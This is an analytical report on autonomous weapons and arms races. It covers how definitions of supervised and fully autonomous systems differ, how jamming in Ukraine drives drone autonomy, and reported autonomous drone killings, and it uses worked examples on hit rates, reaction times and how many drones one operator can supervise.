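# Autonomous weapons and arms races: development costs and the choice between fully autonomous and supervised systems

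## What counts as a supervised or a fully autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Militaries have used some such weapons for decades, mainly guns and missiles that shoot down anything flying toward a ship or base. Others fly out and search for targets. States that expect to fight each other must decide how much of an attack to automate and whether to keep a person who can veto it.

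Imagine a small armed drone that an army sends over a stretch of road to destroy enemy armoured vehicles. It carries a camera, a warhead and software that recognises vehicles. The army could field it in three versions:

- The software marks a vehicle on the operator's screen and the drone keeps circling. It attacks only if she approves.
- The software marks a vehicle and the drone begins its attack. The operator is watching and has a few seconds to cancel.
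- The operator launches the drone and has no further contact with it. She knows which road it will search and what kinds of vehicle it will attack, but she may never learn what it hit.

The hardware is nearly the same in every version. But even the two versions that keep the operator involved behave differently when she does nothing, perhaps because she is busy or the radio has failed. The drone attacks if she can only cancel the attack, but not if it needs her approval first.

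*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the usual labels for the human's role: "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". In this report, a supervised weapon is one whose attacks a person must approve, or can watch and stop in time. A fully autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that no person is able or expected to stop once it is activated.

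### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence from spotting a target to destroying it the kill chain. People divide it in various ways, but five steps are enough here: find, identify, decide, strike, and assess.

The drone finds a target with a sensor that picks an object out of the background. Software then identifies the object by comparing the sensor data with stored patterns, such as the outline of a tank. Target recognition software has existed since the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that its performance fell quickly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. They also point out that it makes mistakes no person would, because it matches patterns mathematically and does not see objects as people do.

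The next step is deciding whether to attack the object now. This decision can be very crude. A landmine follows a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on top lies between two set values. That rule needs no artificial intelligence, and A News, a Turkish outlet, wrote in a November 2026 explainer on the United Nations talks that autonomous weapons in general don't need it either. The strike consists of steering to the target and setting off the warhead. Onboard steering that takes over for the last stretch of flight is called terminal guidance. Afterwards, a person or program assesses whether the attack worked and whether to repeat it.

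A machine can do any of these steps alone while a person does the others. A drone that navigates, spots tanks and flies home by itself is still under human control in the most important respect if it cannot attack until a person agrees. Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore call it "imprecise, if not meaningless" to treat autonomy as a property of a whole system. They look at each function separately, and worry much less about autonomous navigation than about autonomous targeting.

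The software that chooses targets can run outside the weapon that strikes them. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argue that software which combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones can itself amount to an autonomous weapon. This is a good argument, because if a program in a command post picks targets and sends simple drones at them without anyone reviewing its choices, no person has chosen what the drones hit, even though an inspector who took one apart would find almost no autonomy in it.

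### The American definitions

Much of the public debate takes its terms from *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems that replaced a 2012 version. Its glossary has three relevant entries.

- An autonomous weapon system is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it.
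- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that its users intend to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones its operator has selected, decide when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. The department also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody guides after launch, if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the selected targets will be in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

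The classification then depends heavily on what counts as a specific group. The U.S. Department of Defense includes a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. So the imagined drone is semi-autonomous if its operator sends it against a column she has seen on her screen, but autonomous, even with the same code, if she sends it against any tank of a certain model on that road. Some cases are harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a swarm of drones launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

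The American directive's definition of "autonomous" covers both the supervised drone that attacks unless its operator cancels and the drone that nobody can recall. Only the drone that needs approval can be semi-autonomous. The directive's glossary has no separate term for weapons that nobody can stop, so a navy that "already uses autonomous weapons" may or may not have any of that kind.

People also misremember what the directive requires. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that appeared nowhere in U.S. Department of Defense policy. The revised text keeps a looser standard, requiring weapons to let commanders and operators exercise what the department calls "appropriate levels of human judgment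 over the use of force". The core definition barely changed in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the drafters dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person. In June 2026 the White House ordered a further update.

Other bodies define autonomous weapons differently. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote a 2017 British definition that requires an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher-level intent", which would exclude a gun that follows fixed rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A government that owns several autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition could therefore truthfully deny having any under the British one.

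In its loosest usage, "autonomous" means little more than "without a crew". On 30 September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, would build and provide "autonomous and robotic capabilities" across the military. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the mission statement, under which the command is to build "unmanned capabilities", a term that includes drones a pilot flies by remote control from launch to impact. Specialists use the word inconsistently too. Bondar and Mande write in CSIS's paper that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", and some pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements can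 both be true only if "autonomous" means something different in each.

### Where existing weapons fall

Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles in their last seconds of flight. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, its software treats an object on the radar as a target if the object is approaching, is on a path to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within a range the crew has set. In the mode they take to be standard for such guns, the weapon fires without waiting for approval, while a crew member watches and can abort. Larger air defence systems such as Patriot can also run that way or can wait for approval, depending on how close the threat is. The study counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences in 2017, so autonomous weapons in the American sense were common well before the present wave of drones. Almost all of these weapons were defensive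 and had a supervisor.

However, supervision can be minimal. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which shoot at incoming anti-tank missiles. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away, while one that takes half a millisecond can stop a missile fired from 10 metres. No crew member can approve or veto a shot that quickly. The crew can switch the whole system off, but they can hardly supervise any single attack. It seems fair to call such a weapon fully autonomous in each shot, although its targets are projectiles.

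Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from around 1990, is at the far end of the scale. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by diving into it. Harpy flies to an area that its users chose before launch, turns on a seeker that detects radar signals, and attacks the source without anyone approving the attack. This makes it fully autonomous by the definition used here, though its users do limit it beforehand to the area they set and to targets that emit radar signals.

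Boulanin and Verbruggen found that Germany, Britain and the United States each began work on loitering munitions that, like Harpy, had a fully autonomous mode, but none of these projects got past research and development. Cost, technical problems and controversy over letting a machine choose targets all contributed. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. These cases give some reason to doubt that full autonomy is the natural end point of the technology, though the study is from 2017 and a good deal has changed since then because of the war in Ukraine.

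Remotely piloted drones with terminal guidance count as semi-autonomous. Just Security cites early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. An operator flew it by hand until the final dive, when onboard guidance took over and could pursue the chosen target even after the link had failed. Ukraine's drones in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, worked in a broadly similar way. Operators picked the targets, and onboard software could correct the flight path if the radio signal dropped.

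In those last seconds, nobody can call back a Switchblade whose link has failed, and the same is true of a Harpy or an artillery shell. But the Switchblade's operator has seen and chosen a particular vehicle, while the person launching a Harpy has chosen only an area and a type of target, and does not know which radar the munition will hit or when. A weapon's place on the scale therefore depends on both who picked the target and whether anyone can still stop the attack.

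### Moving along the scale

Many weapons can be either supervised or fully autonomous, depending on their settings. One example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can detect a person at up to three kilometres in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step alone, including a spoken warning to the person in its sights. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, DODAAM then gave the gun three modes. In the first, an operator has to enter a password and fire manually. In the second, the gun fires by itself, but an operator can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. The company said that all its customers had chosen the manual mode.

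The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, could similarly be autonomous weapons, but by design and by standing procedure they are run as semi-autonomous ones. Just Security reports that Anduril markets them as having an operator "on the loop", but that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Israel's Harop, a descendant of Harpy, has both an autonomous mode and one in which an operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact.

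A software update, like a switch, can make a supervised weapon fully autonomous. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. If a programmer reverses that rule on a drone that can already recognise vehicles, the drone is supervised while the radio works and fully autonomous once the enemy jams it. The department partly allows for such changes, since it treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous for its review procedure and calls for a new review after a substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets.

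Software may recognize targets well enough when an operator checks every result, but much too poorly for the weapon to act without that check. Making the weapon fit for a new setting can therefore cost a great deal, even though changing the setting costs almost nothing.

### What "arms race" means

The working definition of an arms race here is a build-up in which each side arms largely because of what the other has built or may soon build. Growing arsenals alone do not make an arms race, since a state that buys drones because they are cheaper than artillery shells would buy them even without a rival. It is hard to prove from outside that one state is reacting to another, and Boulanin and Verbruggen were suitably careful in 2017 when they wrote that American emphasis on autonomy "seems to have triggered" responses from Russia and China.

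States can race to build more weapons or to drop safeguards. In a race for quantity, each side tries to build more drones than the other, and more cheaply. The mission of the new American command, as Vincent quotes it, is mostly about this kind of race. Its goals include "scalable, cost-effective" systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an attack or a defence cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. In a race to drop safeguards, each side removes a human check or cuts its testing short because it fears that the other has already done so.

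A version of that fear appears in official American doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, revised targeting guidance states that the speed of war and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

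States can race to build far more weapons without reducing human supervision of them. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, by CSIS's account, and a typical strike by either side there still involves a pilot for every drone and a commander who decides to attack. A state could also remove the operator's ability to cancel an attack from a few hundred weapons without buying any new ones. Budgets and production figures would show the increase in quantity but not the change in supervision, because a drone costs the same to build whether or not its owner sets it to let an operator cancel an attack.

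## Jamming and the loss of the operator's link

Jamming the radio link prevents a drone from attacking if it needs its operator's approval, but not if it chooses its own target. This is the simplest military argument for full autonomy, and the war in Ukraine is the best test of it because both armies jam heavily and depend on small drones. Stepanenko's report for the Institute for the Study of War, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), lists getting past jamming among the reasons Russia and Ukraine are developing drones with AI.

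### How a piloted drone loses its link

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from an onboard camera. One radio signal carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and another carries the video back. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the signal.

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer 250 metres from the drone produces a signal there 400 times as strong as that of an equally powerful transmitter 5 kilometres away. A drone on its final approach is flying away from its pilot and towards any jammer next to the target, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds, when the pilot needs it most.

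CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes two kinds of Russian jammers. Portable ones protect the area within roughly 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or position, and much larger ones with their own generators cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes interfere with Ukrainian drones as well.

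Pilots also lose the link when nobody is jamming it. A hill or a building can block the signal, especially when the drone is flying low. A steep dive can also break the link to the Hornet, a strike drone that connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, by turning the antenna away from the satellite. *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's summary of a Business Insider report from August 2026, attributes this example to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment.

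Jamming of satellite navigation is a separate problem. An FPV pilot can often navigate without GPS by watching the video, but a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres needs another way to find its position.

### What each response changes

The simplest response is to change frequency. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming in 2022. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone, can search for a clear frequency and switch to it automatically when the enemy jams its current one. The operator keeps full control until the enemy jams the new frequency too.

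A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam. It unrolls a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the video. As long as the cable doesn't break, the pilot can choose the target, steer, and call off the attack up to the moment of impact.

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and software finishes the flight. CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. A display warns the pilot when interference is drowning out the signal. He can then switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. Once he can see a target on the video, he locks the software onto it, and the drone dives without further input. If the link still works, he can adjust the aim, for example towards thinner armour.

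Software can also navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, without helping to choose targets. *Multi-drone control* (November 2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes groups of cargo drones that plan their own routes and fly without GPS, while one operator switches between them and takes manual control only for the final minutes. The ministry calls them invulnerable to electronic warfare, which is surely too strong, since it also credits their performance to "secure communications".

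Onboard target selection is the only one of these responses to jamming that takes the choice of target away from a person, and nobody has to see the target before the attack. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that it was working towards drones that could find and attack targets inside a set zone without communications.

### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

Frontline operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in only about 10 to 15% of missions, and that even highly skilled pilots usually manage 30 to 50%. According to the CSIS study, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%.

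These numbers are estimates from interviews. Bondar drew on dozens of conversations with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and reports that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the improvement. But the study does not give the number of flights behind the figures, or compare guided and unguided drones against similar targets under similar jamming. Some of the people interviewed also sell guidance systems. A successful strike may also have done limited damage, because the guidance of the time could usually steer a drone into a tank but not into its most vulnerable spot.

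The figures are also not quite consistent. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% is an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times. The study also reports that drones often need one or two attempts per target with guidance, instead of eight or nine without it, which implies that the success rate rises from about 11–13% to 50–100%. Guidance probably helps a great deal, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much.

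Jamming accounts for only part of the gain. Guidance also compensates for inexperienced pilots, hills that block the signal, and link delays of two to three seconds, which matter a lot when the target is moving. On these figures, a guided drone is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one flown by a highly skilled pilot.

The more serious problem is that people cite such numbers in favour of full autonomy, though the numbers come mostly from supervised weapons. CSIS explains that, in the Ukrainian military's usage, last-mile navigation starts after the operator has confirmed the target. A success rate of 70 to 80% therefore measures how often drones finish attacks that a person has approved. It is very weak evidence of how often software would pick the right target by itself, which is a harder task.

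Good data from 2026 are scarce. *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, relays the defence ministry's claim that new technology automates up to 95% of the work of intercepting enemy drones once an operator has picked the target. This figure is not a hit rate. Zhluktenko called target lock very useful but gave no percentage.

Reports from 2026 also disagree about how far drones have moved toward choosing their own targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine can increasingly do so when jamming prevents human control, but gave no examples or numbers. Two months later, according to УНІАН, Zhluktenko said that all systems on the battlefield still had a human in the loop to a large extent. In other words, there may be exceptions, but most drones still attack targets a person has chosen.

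### The claim about ten Ukrainian drones

The best-known exception became public on 10 June 2026 in a New Scientist article, which the Oxford Internet Institute lists as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". The drones flew to a set area, searched it with AI and attacked whatever they found.

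By Kokhanovskyy's account, as relayed in 24 Канал's *Автономный украинский дрон тайно уничтожал российских солдат*, the drones had no link or video after launch. The people who sent them had decided beforehand to do without a link. Some later accounts make it sound as if the drones were responding to a broken link. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, for example, describes them as "cut off from their communications link" before they relied on their own software.

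Nobody watched the attacks, but Ukrainian forces later sent piloted drones to look at the area. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, quotes the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". According to 24 Канал, nobody has published video or other direct proof. This was an active front line, so another weapon could in principle have killed the soldiers or hit the truck before the piloted drones arrived.

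Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), published two days after the New Scientist article, said that a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, but added "if true". The manufacturer was the source of the claim, so his word cannot also confirm it. In August, the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still said "if confirmed". One possible second source is Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions autonomous killings by Ukrainian quadcopters in 2024 in the same sentence as remarks by Fedorov, but the wording leaves it unclear whether he made the claim himself.

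The test seems plausible, since the parts it needed already existed, but it provides little evidence of how well such drones work. If one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, about three in ten drones hit a target, which is no better than a skilled pilot's rate. The true share may be higher or lower; for example, two drones could have hit the same truck. The result also would not show whether the software could tell a soldier from a civilian, because the drones were set to attack everything in the area.

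Ukraine apparently did not repeat the experiment, because its rules in effect require a person to make the final decision to strike. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment told reporters that his soldiers use drones that lock onto and follow targets, but none that select and attack targets without an operator. Kokhanovskyy now works on interceptors against Russian attack drones, and 24 Канал reports that these still need a person's confirmation, although he would like to remove that requirement.

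### The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded from the wreckage that the drone had been fully autonomous.

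They had several reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none sent out radio signals. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers inside Russian drones of this type and could read the data because it was unencrypted. They reported finding terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack.

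Outsiders have checked only part of this. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia identified from the photographs as its Jetson Orin modules. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Only the Ukrainian side has publicly described the code, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Still, Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before the attack. *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (sUAS News, 2026), which also promotes the interceptors used, reports that Ukrainian units shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in the same region in late June.

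The missing antenna suggests only that nobody could have stopped the drone. The evidence that software chose a target comes from the code, which nobody outside Ukraine seems to have verified.

How much the software chose is also debatable. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators sent the drone to that gas station, and that on the final stretch it picked its own target, probably a propane tank. If the operators chose the target and the software only chose where to hit it, the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the American directive. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was an autonomous weapon that nobody could call back. Bondar took the second view and called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

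The three people died when the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, not because the software mistook them for something else. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building, or might have crashed too. People in Zaporizhzhia have since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt the drones' image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. The sheeting may protect the tanks if it works, but a drone that fails to recognize them will still come down somewhere in the city.

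### A worked example

Jamming makes full autonomy tempting, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an army sends 100 piloted drones against enemy vehicles. The link survives the whole flight for 30 of them, and 60% of those hit the right target, which gives 18 hits. If fully autonomous drones hit the right target on 40% of flights, 100 of them would get 40 hits, more than twice as many, even though each is less accurate than a piloted drone with a working link. At these hit rates, autonomous drones get more hits whenever the link survives on less than two thirds of flights (0.40 ÷ 0.60).

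This sum treats every drone that doesn't hit the right target as harmless, although some hit a civilian car, a friendly vehicle or a decoy. Suppose that a drone with a working link hits a wrong target on 2% of flights and an autonomous drone on 10%. Suppose also that in a third option, the operator approves a target and terminal guidance steers the drone to it. The link then has to last only until she approves, and we can assume it does so on 70% of flights. After that, the drone hits right and wrong targets at the same rates as one with a working link.

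| Per 100 flights (invented numbers) | Flights on which the link lasts long enough | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers until impact | 30 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Operator approves, then terminal guidance | 70 | 42 | 1.4 |
| Fully autonomous | No link needed | 40 | 10 |

The first and last rows show that the autonomous drones hit 22 more right targets and 9.4 more wrong ones. An army should prefer them only if it thinks hitting one wrong target is less bad than missing about 2.3 right ones (22 ÷ 9.4). That choice is easy if the wrong targets are mostly decoys, since hitting a decoy wastes little more than the drone, but much harder if they are civilian buses.

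The option in the middle row does better than full autonomy on both counts, though this depends on the invented 70%. The two-thirds threshold from the first calculation still applies to right targets, but it is now the share of flights on which the link must last until the operator can approve. Keeping the link until then is much easier than keeping it until impact, and a fair argument for full autonomy has to start from this easier requirement.

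### Where supervised drones run out

Fibre-optic drones keep the operator in control throughout, but they can't fly further than their cable, which is at most some tens of kilometres long on small drones. The drone also has to carry the spool, so a longer cable leaves less weight for the battery or the explosive. A steady picture with little delay helps the pilot against moving targets, but a heavier drone turns more slowly, and chasing a vehicle around trees and buildings can snag or break the cable.

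Approval followed by terminal guidance works best against local jamming. CSIS puts the average range of onboard target recognition at about 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The operator can therefore lock onto a vehicle well before the drone enters a jammed circle of 200 to 300 metres. At 20 metres per second, the drone would cross the last 300 metres in 15 seconds. During that time, the operator may be unable to cancel the attack if an ambulance pulls up, for example. The vehicle can also turn or disappear under trees. Makers claim that their systems can hit targets moving at 64 or even 80 kilometres an hour.

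The operator also faces a trade-off in when to approve an attack. While the weapon is far from the target, the link is more likely to hold, but the target is a small shape on often poor analogue video. If she waits for a better view, she may lose the link before she can decide.

Wide-area jamming is harder to deal with because it can cut the link before the target comes into view. Losing the link hardly matters if the target doesn't move. A person can choose an oil refinery from satellite pictures before launch, and the drone can find its way there by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Ukraine's long-range drones cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border in roughly this way, following routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator of the Lyutyi, which flies such missions, told CSIS that he normally receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing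 the target and the flight minute by minute. Operators had also picked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, another fixed target, before the drone took off.

The case for onboard target selection is thus strongest for mobile targets, such as air-defence launchers, that are beyond the reach of a cable, behind wide-area jamming, and too quick to move for anyone to choose them in advance. Supervised weapons can sometimes reach even these. In 2024 the American company Shield AI tested its V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone much larger than an FPV, against seven powerful jammers. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a battery of Buk air-defence missiles and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. This was a single demonstration with the manufacturer's engineers on hand, and an army can't afford to use such an aircraft the way it uses FPV drones. Neither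 army appears to have published how often jamming prevents an operator from choosing a target in time, the figure that would settle the matter.

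## Speed, and how many weapons one person can supervise

Even with a perfect radio link, an operator may be too slow to approve or stop an attack, or may have too many weapons to watch. These problems have different remedies, although people often describe both as war becoming "too fast for humans". An army can add operators so that each has fewer weapons to watch, but this would not make any of them react faster.

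### Reaction time

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound. It skims the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is 20 kilometres away. It hits the ship about 29 seconds later (20,000 ÷ 700).

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. In an invented example, software needs 5 seconds to confirm that the radar echo is a missile, and the ship's interceptor, which also averages 700 metres a second, has to meet the missile at least 2 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point after about 26 seconds and the interceptor takes about 3, so the crew must launch within about 23 seconds. Subtracting the software's 5 seconds leaves about 18 for a person to decide, which is tight but feasible.

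However, the interceptor may miss. To leave time for a second attempt, the crew would want the first interceptor to meet the missile much further out, say 8 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point after 17.1 seconds and the interceptor needs 11.4 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within 5.7 seconds. The software takes 5 of those seconds, which would leave a person 0.7 seconds to look at the screen, understand it, and press a button.

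This is why navies automated their last line of defence decades ago, with guns such as Phalanx. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that militaries intend such weapons to fire on their own only when people would not have time to respond. Klare notes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019) that Phalanx cannot go looking for enemies to attack.

If a tired sailor needs ten seconds to understand the display, a gun that waits for her approval may fire too late to stop the missile, while one that fires unless she stops it will shoot in time. The crew also decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, an important choice they make well before any missile appears. In open water with an enemy nearby, very few things that fly straight at a warship at 700 metres a second are harmless, since even an airliner cruises at only about 250. The software can therefore use simple rules and still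 be right nearly every time, though a mistake could mean shooting down a friendly aircraft.

### Attacks on slow or fixed targets

These reasons mostly don't apply when the target is slow or stationary. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover the 20 kilometres that the missile covers in 29 seconds, and a fuel depot doesn't move. A small drone that recognises a parked vehicle from 1 kilometre away and flies at 20 metres a second needs 50 seconds to reach it. An operator who takes 10 seconds to decide uses a fifth of that time, and if she is still unsure, the drone can usually circle.

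A person has more time to check a target in an attack on military trucks than in defending a ship against missiles. The attacker usually chooses when to strike, and a late decision typically means that a truck gets away or a drone runs low on battery. In missile defence, the enemy chooses when to attack, and a late response means a damaged or sunken ship. There is also more reason for a person to check when the targets are trucks, because they are harder for software to identify. A road contains many more vehicles that look like military trucks than the sea contains objects that behave like missiles.

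Even in air defence, a person often has minutes to decide. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, which helps explain how Ukrainian interceptor drones can still wait for a person's confirmation.

Some targets, however, are exposed only briefly. A rocket launcher may fire and drive off within a few minutes, and a radar can switch off as soon as its crew suspect an attack. In 2017, the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could find and attack targets autonomously were loitering munitions such as Harpy. A radar that is on for only a short time is probably the best case for letting a weapon attack at once, but few land targets are exposed so briefly.

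### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines that one operator can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for it:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 drones, a number called the fan-out. After attending to one drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time to spend 20 seconds on each of the other six.

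Seven is a rather optimistic upper limit, because it requires the operator to be busy every second of her shift. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Paul Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone needs 20 seconds of attention in every 140, so seven drones would keep her busy 100% of the time, five 71% and four 57%. An army that applied the 70% limit would give her four drones, or five if it let her go slightly over.

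The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to increase with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which drone to help, work out its situation, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into commands. With more drones, choosing takes longer, and working out the situation gets harder because she has forgotten more since she last looked at that drone. They think this last problem probably limits fan-out more than any other, however capable the robots are.

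If every extra drone adds just 2 seconds to each interaction in the example, the fan-out drops from 7 to 5. With five drones, each interaction takes 28 seconds, so the operator can attend to the other four in 112 seconds, just within the 120 seconds that a drone can be left alone. With six, each interaction takes 30 seconds, so she needs 150 seconds to attend to the other five, which exceeds the limit.

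Software can direct an operator to the drone that most needs attention, but it has to identify that drone correctly. Olsen and Goodrich compare this with a security system that shows a guard whichever camera detects the most movement, which in a windstorm would mean showing him trees all night. They also warn that the guard may take longer to understand a picture if he doesn't know why the system chose it.

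Trust also matters, because people intervene early when they doubt a machine. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), a robotics conference paper, separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on how many robots one person can manage, and the actual number falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models, which do not make this distinction, both overestimated how many robots people could manage.

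### When everything happens at once

The worst problem, which averages don't show, is that drones in an attack tend to need decisions at the same time. Suppose each drone in a group can fly alone for 30 minutes and then needs a 10-second decision about whether to attack. The formula gives a fan-out of 181 (1,800 ÷ 10 + 1). But if 30 of the drones reach the enemy together and find 30 possible targets in a 90-second window, the decisions take 300 seconds of work. One operator can make nine of them before the window closes, so the army needs four operators (30 ÷ 9 = 3.3, rounded up).

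If the army has only one operator, 21 targets go unexamined. If the drones need approval, 21 of them don't attack, but if the operator can only cancel attacks, all 21 go ahead. Those 21 drones are then in effect fully autonomous, even though each has a supervisor on paper and nobody has changed a setting.

There are several ways around this that keep a person in charge:

- The army can assign four operators. Each would still handle seven or eight drones, compared with the one pilot per drone that is usual in Ukraine.
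- The drones can arrive in smaller groups, or circle for another three and a half minutes, so that one operator has the full 300 seconds. This gives the enemy more time to hide or to shoot them down.
- The operator can approve groups of targets. If the 30 vehicles are in six columns and she needs 15 seconds to judge each column, she can just finish in 90 seconds. She may miss a bus in the middle of one.

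She could also get through all 30 targets in time by spending 3 seconds on each instead of 10, but at that pace she might accept whatever the software suggested.

Ukraine's cargo drones have the same problem in a milder form. An operator flies each one by hand at the end of its flight, so two drones that arrive together need two operators unless one of the drones can wait.

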